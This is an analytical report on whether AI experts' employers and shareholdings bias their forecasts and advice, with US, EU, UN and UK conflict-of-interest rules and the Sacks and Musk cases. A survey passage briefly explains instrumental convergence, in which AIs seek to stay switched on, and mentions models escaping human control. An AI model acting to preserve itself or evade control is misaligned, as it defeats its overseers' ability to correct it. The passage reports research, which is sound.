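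The labs' chief executives predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, but most panelists rejected such short timelines. The clearest gap in the results is between these executives and everyone else, including other people in the industry. The executives may be promoting their companies, or they may have seen more than others have. Unusually confident people may also be more likely to end up running AI companies.

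Open Philanthropy and Craig Falls, a private donor, funded the work. Open Philanthropy's main donors worry about AI and had invested early in Anthropic. The work found that most experts expect much slower progress than lab leaders do, which doesn't obviously suit a funder who worries about AI or one who has invested in an AI company.

A later survey about the economy found much the same pattern. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in each group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%, and views differed much more within the groups than between them. Disagreement about the long run was mostly over what very capable AI would do to the economy rather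 than how soon it would arrive. Open Philanthropy paid for this survey too, and it can't have included many lab employees.

LEAP's first three rounds mostly covered AI's progress and uses, so they can't be used to determine whether fear of AI varies by employer. One question about the overall speed of progress is also a poor measure of a panelist's own view, because it asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios in 2030. The blogger titotal pointed this out after the institute reported the answers as if they were probabilities. A lab employee who expects rapid progress but thinks the other panelists will be hard to convince would give rapid progress a low figure.

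The panel's ninth round, in May and June 2026, included questions about catastrophe. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert sees a 10% chance that by 2100 AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, compared with 2% if progress is slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* compares experts with superforecasters and the public but doesn't compare lab staff with other experts, and neither do the institute's summaries of the fourth and eighth rounds. The panel's data could show whether lab staff consider AI more dangerous than other experts do, though only roughly, because few lab staff take part.

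Other expert surveys have the same gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a panel about 24 risks. They state that some panelists may work for organisations with commercial or policy interests in AI. According to the University of Queensland (2026), the researchers limited the influence of individual interests by collecting answers anonymously and publishing only combined results. Anonymity probably helps people speak freely. But combining the answers can't remove a bias that most of the panel shares, and it prevents readers from checking whether answers varied with the panelists' employers.

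### Trust in companies

Experts' employers seem to matter more when experts are asked whether they trust AI companies. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 experts in the United States between August and October 2024, using the programs of 21 AI conferences to find them. The table shows how experts at universities and companies answered three questions.

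| View | Universities | Companies | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 39% | 21 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 56% | 48% | 8 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 55% | 63% | 8 |

The gap on trusting companies is more than twice as large as the gap on AI's effects. Part of it may come from university experts' broader distrust of institutions, since they also had less confidence in the government, but most of it seems specific to companies.

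Gender predicted experts' views of AI's effects much better than employer did. Pew Research Center found that 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female experts expected a positive effect, a gap of 27 points, compared with eight points between experts at companies and universities. If a larger share of the company experts were men, that could explain some of the eight-point gap, but the share would have to be about 30 percentage points higher to explain all of it.

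The trust gap may exist because company staff are loyal, because they have seen careful work that outsiders haven't, or because people who consider AI companies irresponsible avoid working for them. The survey can't separate these explanations. It also counts every private business as a company, so most of these experts may never have worked at a frontier lab. The answers represent only the people who replied.

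Employment may affect people's trust in AI companies more than it affects their forecasts, because forecasts can be scored. A forecast of a test score will turn out to be right or wrong, and LEAP pays people to be right. There is no agreed way to score an opinion about whether a company is responsible, so loyalty and resentment may have more influence. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two surveys asked different people at different times. If it holds, officials can rely on lab staff more to predict when a model will be able to do something than to judge whether their company will handle it well.

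### Familiarity and kinds of disagreement

Some experts may dismiss the danger because they have never studied the arguments for it. Field (2025) tested this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
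|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI that outdoes the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics and industry staff gave similar answers, although their employers have very different interests. Industry staff were slightly less likely than academics to believe that existing methods would produce such powerful AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were hyping AI. Safety researchers differed from both groups. But the samples were tiny. The safety researchers' averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh and the industry averages are exact multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that only about seven safety researchers and 14 industry staff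 answered these questions.

Field also asked how well people knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The link was clearer for scalable oversight, methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Of the people who knew this idea, 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

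It isn't clear that learning about AI risk makes people worried, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned each respondent to read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article. None had a clear effect on opinions. Respondents read for only five minutes, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from longer study.

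A Cambridge fellowship program for people who work on AI risk funded the survey and supplied most of the safety researchers. Such a funder might like the conclusion that sceptics are uninformed, but Field still reports the experiment's null result.

An earlier project gave sceptics much longer exposure to the arguments, through discussions among 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides hardly converged, so unfamiliarity with the arguments can't have been the main reason they disagreed.

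In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) examined what kinds of claims divide optimists and pessimists about AI risk. They used several language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and had two people check the results for 30 speakers. The models broke each argument into premises and labeled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for pairs of premises that couldn't both be true.

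On the danger of extinction, 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs reached incompatible conclusions. The speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers advanced AI uncontrollable, both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values and definitions mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where speakers disagreed about whether comfort from a machine counts as real human connection.

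Money could still influence these disagreements. Someone who wants to believe their company is harmless is more likely to adopt a comforting forecast than to say they value money over human lives, and Koçak and colleagues' method would record this as a difference in forecasts. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about speakers' motives. But their study suggests a way to make progress without knowing those motives, because some forecasts eventually prove right or wrong.

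### When interested people made better forecasts

AI company leaders, who have the most money at stake, have been among the better forecasters of AI progress over the last year and a half. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's estimate, the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

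The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems until about 2054. There are seven of these problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026, and Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October.

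Some experts may have underestimated this progress because they discounted claims from people with a stake in AI. In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do so within 12 to 18 months. According to Murphy and colleagues, most LEAP panelists who thought success unlikely didn't mention this, and a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One panelist instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes and sells no AI. He had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from contributing anything serious. About 20 months after DeepMind's claim, OpenAI announced a solution to the problem DeepMind had been working on. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, an investor in AI companies, also predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry,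 called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Company leaders may have forecast well because they see models months before the public does. But progress was unusually fast in this period, so a leader who always predicts rapid progress would also have looked well informed. Forecasts for a slow year would better test whether leaders know more.

The verdict also depends on which forecasts one scores, and how. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks some of the boldest public predictions and found that only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 came true. The misses include Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and a forecast about AI writing code by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A tally like this counts a prediction that comes true six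 months late as a failure, though it would be nearly a success by Todd's standard.

Todd isn't neutral either. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that encourages people to work on AI risk and has received much of its money from Open Philanthropy. In early 2025 he argued publicly that AI might match people at most work by 2030. He does report his own forecasting mistakes, and in most of them he was also too cautious. For example, he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

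LEAP's own results support his main point. In late 2025 the median panelist expected AI to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. People with no AI product to sell have since moved towards the company leaders' view. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 that were made nine months apart. On its scale, 8 is comparable to the impact of electricity and 9 to that of agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

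These forecasts were about what AI can do and how much people will use it, and people who are good at such forecasts may not be good at predicting danger. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's abilities well often did so by extending trends on a graph, which works badly for politics or culture. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up and whose political ones mostly didn't. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether a powerful model would escape human control or whether a government would stop a company in time. An official could reasonably accept a lab's forecast that its next model will be much more capable and still doubt the lab's assurance that the model will be safe.

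### Selection

Even if lab staff hold different views from other researchers, their employers might not have influenced them, because people choose where to work. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 AI researchers expect extremely powerful AI within a few years, and 30% of them take jobs at frontier labs, compared with 5% of the rest. The labs then employ 1,000 researchers, and 60% of them expect powerful AI soon, while about 16% of the 9,000 researchers elsewhere do. A survey would show this gap even though nobody had changed their mind.

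AI companies probably attract people who already expect AI to transform the world, because that belief gives them a reason to join, whether to get rich or to make AI safer. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, so their concerns came before their Anthropic shares. Similarly, a charity that works on extinction risk mostly attracts applicants who think extinction is possible, and a researcher who considers language models overrated has less reason to leave a university for a lab.

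In LEAP, industry respondents didn't expect noticeably faster progress than economists did, which limits how strong this selection can be across the industry as a whole. It could still be strong at the few labs that are barely represented in the panel, as the gap between lab staff and academics in the interviews about automating AI research suggests.

Beliefs can also determine how much equity a person owns. Imagine two engineers who can each choose between $1 million in shares and $1.5 million in cash, paid over the same period. The one who expects the company's value to triple takes the shares, and the one who expects it to halve takes the cash. A researcher who later surveyed them would find that the shareholder was more confident about AI, and might wrongly conclude that owning shares had caused the confidence. People who lose faith in a company also have more reason to sell their shares,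 which adds to the problem.

People also leave because of their beliefs. Coxon and Kokotajlo both resigned over how their companies were handling AI risk. When worried people leave, the remaining staff are less worried on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. A survey of only current employees could therefore make it look as if working at a lab reduces people's concern.

An official who hears only from lab staff gets one side of the argument, whether the labs changed their employees' minds or hired people who already agreed. The distinction matters more when choosing a remedy, because making an adviser sell shares won't change a conviction that led the adviser to join the lab.

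### A study that could separate the explanations

Nobody has yet published a study that follows the same AI experts through changes of job and sales of shares. It would need to recruit people before they move, including doctoral students close to finishing, academics, government testers, and staff of labs and charities. Every few months it would ask them the same questions:

- forecasts with a known resolution date, such as a test score, with payment for accuracy;
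- the chance that AI causes a catastrophe;
- whether they support a specific rule, such as outside testing before release;
- how far they trust each of the main labs.

The researchers would also record each person's employer, main funder and approximate shareholdings, and check the holdings against documents if the person agreed. They would treat a grant from a donor who fears AI the same way as a job at a lab.

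The timing of a change in views would help to show its cause. If people who join labs already held different views from others a year earlier, selection explains the difference. If their views shift only after they arrive, the job probably had an effect, but the cause may be what they learned rather than a financial interest. Tracking their views after they leave and sell their shares could help to distinguish these two causes. A bias that comes from owning shares should fade after they sell, while the effect of knowledge should last at least for a while.

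People choose when to change jobs or sell shares, so the study would need changes in their circumstances that they didn't choose. Anthropic's lock-up provides one, because its staff can't sell most of their shares until set dates in 2027. The researchers could survey staff just before and after each date and compare them with staff at other labs. They should group people by whether they were allowed to sell rather than whether they did, because those who sell may already have lost confidence in the company. The comparison would still be imperfect because the dates follow Anthropic's earnings reports, which also bring news about the company. For job moves, the best comparison is between people who accepted a lab's offer and people who would have accepted one but narrowly missed getting it.

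The study could also separate what people believe from what they are willing to say by randomly assigning respondents to answer either anonymously or for publication under their names. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure how much people hold back. A large difference among lab staff would support Hinton's accusation if the named answers were more reassuring, and Ng's if they were more alarming. Charity staff might also hold back.

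LEAP's panel may be nearly large enough to begin testing whether experts' estimates shift when they change employer. The institute plans to survey its 339 experts for at least three years. If a tenth of them changed employer each year, about 100 would have moved by the end and 240 would not. If a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe typically drifted by 15 percentage points over that time for unrelated reasons, a study of this size would have a four in five chance of detecting an average shift of five points among the movers. But many of them would move between universities and only a few would join or leave a frontier lab, so the institute would need to recruit far more people who are likely to join or leave one.

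At the rate industry staff joined LEAP, a study would have to invite about 4,000 lab employees to recruit 140. The labs could make recruitment easier by telling their staff that they may take part.

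## Rules on recusal, divestment, waivers and disclosure

Governments can't wait for such a study before they decide who may advise them, so their rules deal with the interest itself. An official with an interest may have to step out of a decision (recusal), sell the holding (divestment) or report the interest (disclosure), or may get permission to take part despite it (a waiver). Stricter rules remove more temptation, but they can also stop the government from using the expertise it hired the official for.

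### A researcher joins CAISI

Suppose a researcher left Anthropic and joined CAISI in December 2026. The researcher had 10,000 vested shares when the company listed, sold the 1,000 that the lock-up allowed on the first day, and still has 9,000, worth $747,000 at the listing price of $83. The researcher's spouse is an engineer at Google who owns $100,000 of shares in its parent company, Alphabet, and has another $300,000 that haven't vested.

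The most important law for the researcher is 18 USC 208, a criminal statute. It bars executive branch employees from "participating personally and substantially in a particular Government matter" that will affect their financial interests, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *18 U.S.C. § 208* (1994). Giving advice counts as participating, even if someone else makes the decision. The maximum sentence is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

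Under the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the ban applies only if the matter would have a "direct and predictable effect" on the interest. The effect can be tiny, but it can't depend on a long chain of guesses. A particular matter may involve one company, such as a test of Anthropic's latest model, or a distinct group of companies, such as a rule for frontier labs. A plan to improve science teaching isn't a particular matter, because it would affect too many different people. So the researcher may not test Anthropic's models or help to write a rule that would clearly raise the labs' costs. A test of an OpenAI model is harder to classify. A bad result might lead customers to switch to Anthropic, and an ethics lawyer would have to judge whether that effect is direct enough.

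The law also covers the interests of the official's spouse, minor children and business partners, of any organisation where the official is a director or employee, and of any employer with whom the official is negotiating a job. The spouse's Alphabet stock therefore bars the researcher from work on Google's models too. If the couple weren't married, the criminal law wouldn't apply to that stock, although a separate rule on impartiality covers members of the same household.

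#### Small holdings and the listing

Officials may ignore some small holdings. For a matter that involves a specific company, the limit is $15,000 of publicly traded stock across the whole family. The Office of Government Ethics raised this limit from $5,000 in 2002 (*67 FR 12443*). For general rules, the limits are $25,000 in any one affected company and $50,000 in all of them combined. Diversified mutual funds are exempt at any value.

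While Anthropic was private, the criminal law's exemption for small shareholdings did not cover an official with even one share. Now that the shares trade on the Nasdaq, an official can keep up to 180 of them at the listing price and still test Anthropic's models without breaking that law. If the price rises, an official with 180 shares would have to sell some or stop testing the models.

The listing helps someone with 9,000 shares much less. The lock-up should let the researcher sell another 3,500 after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, which would leave 5,500, worth $456,500. The researcher probably can't get below 180 shares until late 2027. Private shares were also hard to sell, but a holder with a buyer and the company's consent could sell everything at once, as Collin Burns reportedly did in April 2026.

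The listing also creates a risk of insider trading. A CAISI employee may learn unpublished facts about a lab's models, and selling the lab's shares while knowing them could be illegal. The researcher would be safer setting up an automatic selling plan before seeing any test results.

An agency can also ban certain holdings. The regulator of US national banks bars some of its staff from owning bank stock, and the $15,000 exemption doesn't protect an employee who breaks that ban, according to an example in the regulation, as reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles.

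#### The former employer

Selling the shares wouldn't immediately free the researcher to test Anthropic's models. For a year after leaving a company, an official shouldn't work on a matter in which the company is a party if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can authorise the work if its need for the official outweighs that concern. The same rule covers a spouse's employer for as long as the spouse works there. President Biden extended the one-year period to two years for political appointees, but Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

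A special payment of more than $10,000 from a former employer leads to stricter recusal. If Anthropic learned of the researcher's move and then let $50,000 of unvested shares vest early as a favor, the researcher would have to avoid Anthropic's matters for two years.

The one-year rule applies to matters with specific parties, so it wouldn't stop the researcher from helping to write general rules. The locked-up shares would, and losing that help is most of the harm the lock-up does to CAISI.

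| Work at CAISI | In December 2026 | Once the couple have sold all the shares they can |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an Anthropic model | No | Yes, after the first year or with authorisation |
| Testing a Google model | No | No, because of the spouse's unvested stock |
| Testing an OpenAI model | Only if the result wouldn't directly affect Anthropic or Alphabet | Only if the result wouldn't directly affect Alphabet |
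| Writing a rule that raises frontier labs' costs | No | Only with a waiver for the unvested stock |
| Developing test methods that affect no particular lab | Yes | Yes |

#### Tax on a forced sale

Selling shares to take a government job can produce a large tax bill. If the researcher had bought the remaining 9,000 shares at $2.91 each, selling them at the listing price would produce a profit of about $721,000. At the top federal tax rate on capital gains, 23.8%, the tax would be roughly $172,000.

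An official can defer capital gains tax on divested assets with a certificate of divestiture from the US Office of Government Ethics. The official must get the certificate before selling and put the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The tax is then due when the official sells those investments. Someone who sells before starting the job gets no relief, and neither do special government employees, who serve for up to 130 days a year.

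#### Waivers

The researcher's agency can waive the criminal ban in writing if it decides that the interest isn't substantial enough to affect the researcher's integrity. It must grant the waiver before the researcher acts and should consult the ethics office where practicable, but it doesn't need that office's consent. CAISI might reasonably waive the ban for the spouse's unvested Alphabet stock so that the researcher could work on general rules. A waiver for testing Google's models would be much harder to defend.

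Members of federal advisory committees can get a waiver under an easier test, which requires the government's need for their services to outweigh the potential conflict. A standing exemption also lets them advise on general rules that affect their employer, but it doesn't cover their shares in that employer.

#### Disclosure and leaving

Senior officials file public financial reports, while many junior and part-time officials file confidential ones. The Trump administration has created a category, Schedule Policy/Career, that makes career staff who influence policy easier to dismiss. Under a July 2026 Office of Government Ethics rule, *91 FR 46239*, a post that moves into this category keeps its old reporting status, so the move doesn't make a policy official's finances public.

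When the researcher starts negotiating a job with a lab, they must stop working on matters that affect it. After they leave, 18 USC 207 permanently bars them from representing anyone before the government on a specific matter in which they took a substantial part, such as the test of a particular model. The ban lasts two years for specific matters that were only under their official responsibility in their last year. The most senior officials also can't lobby their old agency on anyone's behalf for at least a year. But the researcher could join OpenAI the day after leaving and help it prepare internally for CAISI's tests, as long as they disclosed nothing confidential.

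### David Sacks

Sacks's case shows how much a waiver can allow. In December 2024, Trump chose him as White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, a post that became known as "AI and crypto czar". He served as a special government employee while remaining a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. In a letter to the ethics office published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, cited press reports that his role had shrunk because he didn't want to give up Craft or become a full-time employee. Sacks had said publicly that he would split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley.

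#### What he sold and what he kept

Before starting the job, Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency and related investments, of which at least $85 million was Sacks's own, according to NBC New York. Axios (2025) reported in June on a White House memo that said Sacks was also divesting stakes in companies that build large AI models or run huge data centers, including xAI and Meta. He also sold his stake in Amazon. As a special government employee, he could not use a certificate of divestiture to defer tax on these sales.

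David Sacks and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). He also kept hard-to-sell shares in private cryptocurrency companies.

The White House issued waivers so that Sacks could work on policies affecting investments he had kept. Warren's letter quotes the March 5, 2025 waiver for cryptocurrency. In it, the White House accepted that Sacks could affect the value of his own investments. But his private cryptocurrency holdings made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, which the White House considered "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of his work.

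Using a percentage makes some sense, since $10,000 matters less to a billionaire than to a junior engineer, but it lets the richest officials keep the most. If Sacks's investments totaled $1 billion, 3.8% would be $38 million, about 2,500 times the $15,000 limit for small holdings. The public couldn't calculate the actual amount because his financial report was confidential.

#### The New York Times investigation and his reply

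In November 2025 the New York Times reported that Sacks had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His public filings classed 438 of these investments as software or hardware companies, though the companies marketed themselves as AI companies or sold AI services. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* describes this finding in more detail. The Times concluded that he "has positioned himself to personally benefit" from his role, according to Fortune (2025).

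The count exaggerates the conflict in one way, because by 2025 almost every software start-up advertised some use of AI. It also doesn't show how much each stake was worth or which policies would have raised its value. But the classification matters, because a waiver based on the share of someone's wealth in AI will look much safer if most companies that sell AI services are classified as software companies.

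Sacks denied profiting. He said on his podcast that the job had "actually cost me a lot of money" because he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments. He accused the Times of distorting the facts and hired a defamation law firm to write to the newspaper, which stood by its reporting. Technology executives, including Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce, publicly defended him.

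His claim about the cost may well be true, especially since AI companies' values have risen so much. But it doesn't rule out a conflict of interest, because an official can lose money on the shares he sold and still gain from a policy that helps the ones he kept.

Sacks also said that the ethics office had approved his waivers and found no conflicts among Craft's investments. But the law requires only consultation, and according to the cryptocurrency waiver, the final decision belonged to the agency, in this case the White House. Trump had fired the ethics office's director a few weeks earlier, and Warren couldn't tell whether the office had supported the waiver. The claim that there was no conflict is also odd, since an official with no financial interest in a matter doesn't need a waiver.

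Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. She mainly criticized them for lacking an objective analysis showing how the public benefited.

None of this shows that Sacks gave bad advice. In December 2025 he helped shape an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws the administration considered onerous. The order could help many of Craft's companies, and OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it. There is also an ordinary policy argument for the order, which is that small companies find it hard to follow 50 different sets of rules. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants limits on advanced AI, told NPR that his bigger problem with Sacks was "his judgment", not his conflicts.

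#### The 130-day limit and his present role

In September 2025 Senator Warren and other Democrats asked whether Sacks had stayed in the job too long. If he had worked every business day since the inauguration, he would have reached his 130th day on July 25, according to Warren's office (2025). Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury had proposed a bill that would have required the ethics office's consent to his waivers, made his financial report public, and forced him to recuse himself from more matters.

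Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. The Daily Signal reported that his 130 days weren't consecutive. That could explain how they lasted 14 months, but outsiders can't check without a published record of the days he worked.

He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* reports that 12 of the 13 people Trump had named to the council were leading technology executives, including the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Many of them would have to sell enormous stakes to remove their conflicts, so the council can hardly work without waivers or careful limits on what it discusses.

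Sacks is still influential. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* called him the top Trump adviser on AI and quoted him as saying that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Trump said that month that he would appoint a new AI czar (Gold 2026, *New Trump AI adviser won’t fix industry’s problems*). Sacks has strongly opposed AI companies' calls for the government to coordinate a slowdown.

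Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation, has repeated David Sacks's arguments. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm. Craft said it isn't a donor to the group or involved in it, and that its employees may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. US conflict law wouldn't normally treat the directors' ties to Craft as Sacks's own financial interest, but someone weighing the group's advice would still want to know about them.

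### Elon Musk

Musk was a special government employee from January to May 2025. He led DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, while running xAI, Tesla and SpaceX. Because he ran xAI, conflict-of-interest law treated its interests as his own, even if he sold his shares. In an exchange broadcast by Democracy Now!, a reporter told Musk that the White House had said he would identify his own conflicts and excuse himself.

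Self-policing was a weak safeguard for someone whose team worked across so many agencies. In May 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE was using xAI's chatbot, Grok, to analyse government data and had encouraged its use at the Department of Homeland Security. The department denied that DOGE had pushed staff to use any particular product. Two months later xAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI won similar ones, so the contract is little evidence of favouritism.

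### The EU, the UN and Britain

Other bodies are either stricter or more lenient than US law towards experts with conflicts of interest. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel that advises the European Commission's AI Office and can alert it to dangerous models. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel in August 2025 to summarise evidence on AI for governments. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's staff must follow the general rules for civil servants.

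| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | UK civil service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Up to 60 independent experts | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Government officials |
| What they declare | Their interests, in public | Financial, professional and personal conflicts | Business interests and shares, including close family's, that their post could benefit |
| What the rules exclude | Experts who aren't independent of AI providers | UN employees, and more than two members from one country or organisation | Any holding or task that the department tells them to give up |
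| Who checks | The AI Office | No separate enforcement body | The department |

The EU rule is the strictest about employers. It excludes lab staff, so the panel has to learn about unpublished methods in other ways, such as asking the Commission to demand information from a company. The Act doesn't define independence, so it is unclear whether a professor who uses a lab's computing credits is independent of that lab.

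The UN panel can include people from AI companies. It writes assessments rather than rules, so a biased member can do less harm. The cap on members from one organisation also keeps any single company from dominating, but members from rival labs could still share an interest in lax rules.

Britain relies on managers to handle officials' conflicts of interest. A department can tell an official to sell shares or stay out of a decision, and an official who refuses risks disciplinary action under the employment rules. This is more flexible than a criminal law because the department can adjust the remedy to the job, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the public sees few of the officials' declarations of interests. For up to two years after leaving, officials may need permission to take a new job, and since October 2025 the Civil Service Commission has advised on the most senior cases.

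Ian Hogarth, an investor, became chair of what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, soon after publicly warning about "God-like AI". The British government announced some of the terms of his appointment, including that he would sell his personal holdings in companies that build large AI models or tools to make them safe. Sacks, who played down the danger of AI, also gave up stakes in leading AI developers.

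### Whether disclosure helps the person who hears it

Disclosure seems like an easy remedy because it lets an interested expert speak and leaves listeners to adjust. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* by asking students to estimate the value of jars of coins. The estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more for accuracy. Before answering, they each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

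Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and only some of the estimators they advised learned of this incentive.

| What the adviser earned money for | Average suggestion | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

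Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by about $4 more. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, so their estimates were higher. They earned less than the estimators who hadn't been told, while their advisers earned more than those whose conflict wasn't disclosed.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for this behavior. The advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, much as in the cheap-talk model, or they may have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. Unlike the regulator in that model, the estimators couldn't work out the right discount. Even people who distrust a number tend to start from it and adjust too little.

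Advice on AI differs from this experiment, in which the students had no professional reputation to lose and the estimators had nobody to consult. An official can ask a second expert, demand test logs, or compare an adviser's earlier forecasts with what happened. Disclosure is more useful when it prompts one of these checks than when it leaves one person to guess how much to discount the advice.

Disclosure may also work by deterring people from taking on conflicts. In experiments by Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein (2014), advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict were more likely to refuse it if they had to disclose it. An academic deciding whether to take a lab's consulting fee has that choice, but an engineer who has already been paid in Anthropic shares has it only if they can sell them.

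### How interested drug advisers voted

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts whether to approve new drugs, and it has let some experts vote despite ties to the drug's maker. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analyzes 15,739 votes by 1,379 panel members at meetings between 1997 and 2011.

Members with a financial tie only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties, with odds 1.49 times as high. If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with this tie would have a 60% chance. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds were 4.97 times as high, which would raise the chance from 50% to 83%.

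Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias. Their odds of a favorable vote were 1.16 times as high as those of members with no ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps their interests roughly cancelled out, or perhaps companies compete to hire the most respected experts, who are also the most independent.

Like the study of doctors who supported calcium-channel blockers, this one can't show that the payments changed anyone's mind. Whether or not they did, the pattern suggests that someone choosing a panel to consider a particular model should worry more about an expert tied to one lab than about one with small ties to several. But when the question is whether to regulate all the labs, ties to several of them may all bias the expert in the same direction.

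Biased votes also don't always change the result. Peter Lurie and colleagues (2006) examined FDA drug panels from 2001 to 2004 and found that removing members with conflicts would have made many votes less favorable to the drug under review but wouldn't have changed the majority at any meeting. A large panel can outvote a few members with conflicts, a safeguard that is missing when a White House relies on one main adviser on AI.

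### The cost in expertise

Recusal causes the most disruption when nobody else can do the recused person's job. CAISI has had testing agreements with five AI companies, and a tester who has to avoid Anthropic and Google can still work on models from the other three. If CAISI had ten testers, two hired from each company, eight could test any given model without ever having worked for its maker. Recusal is therefore a good remedy for a team of testers, but a poor one for the director or a president's main AI adviser, who can't share out decisions so easily.

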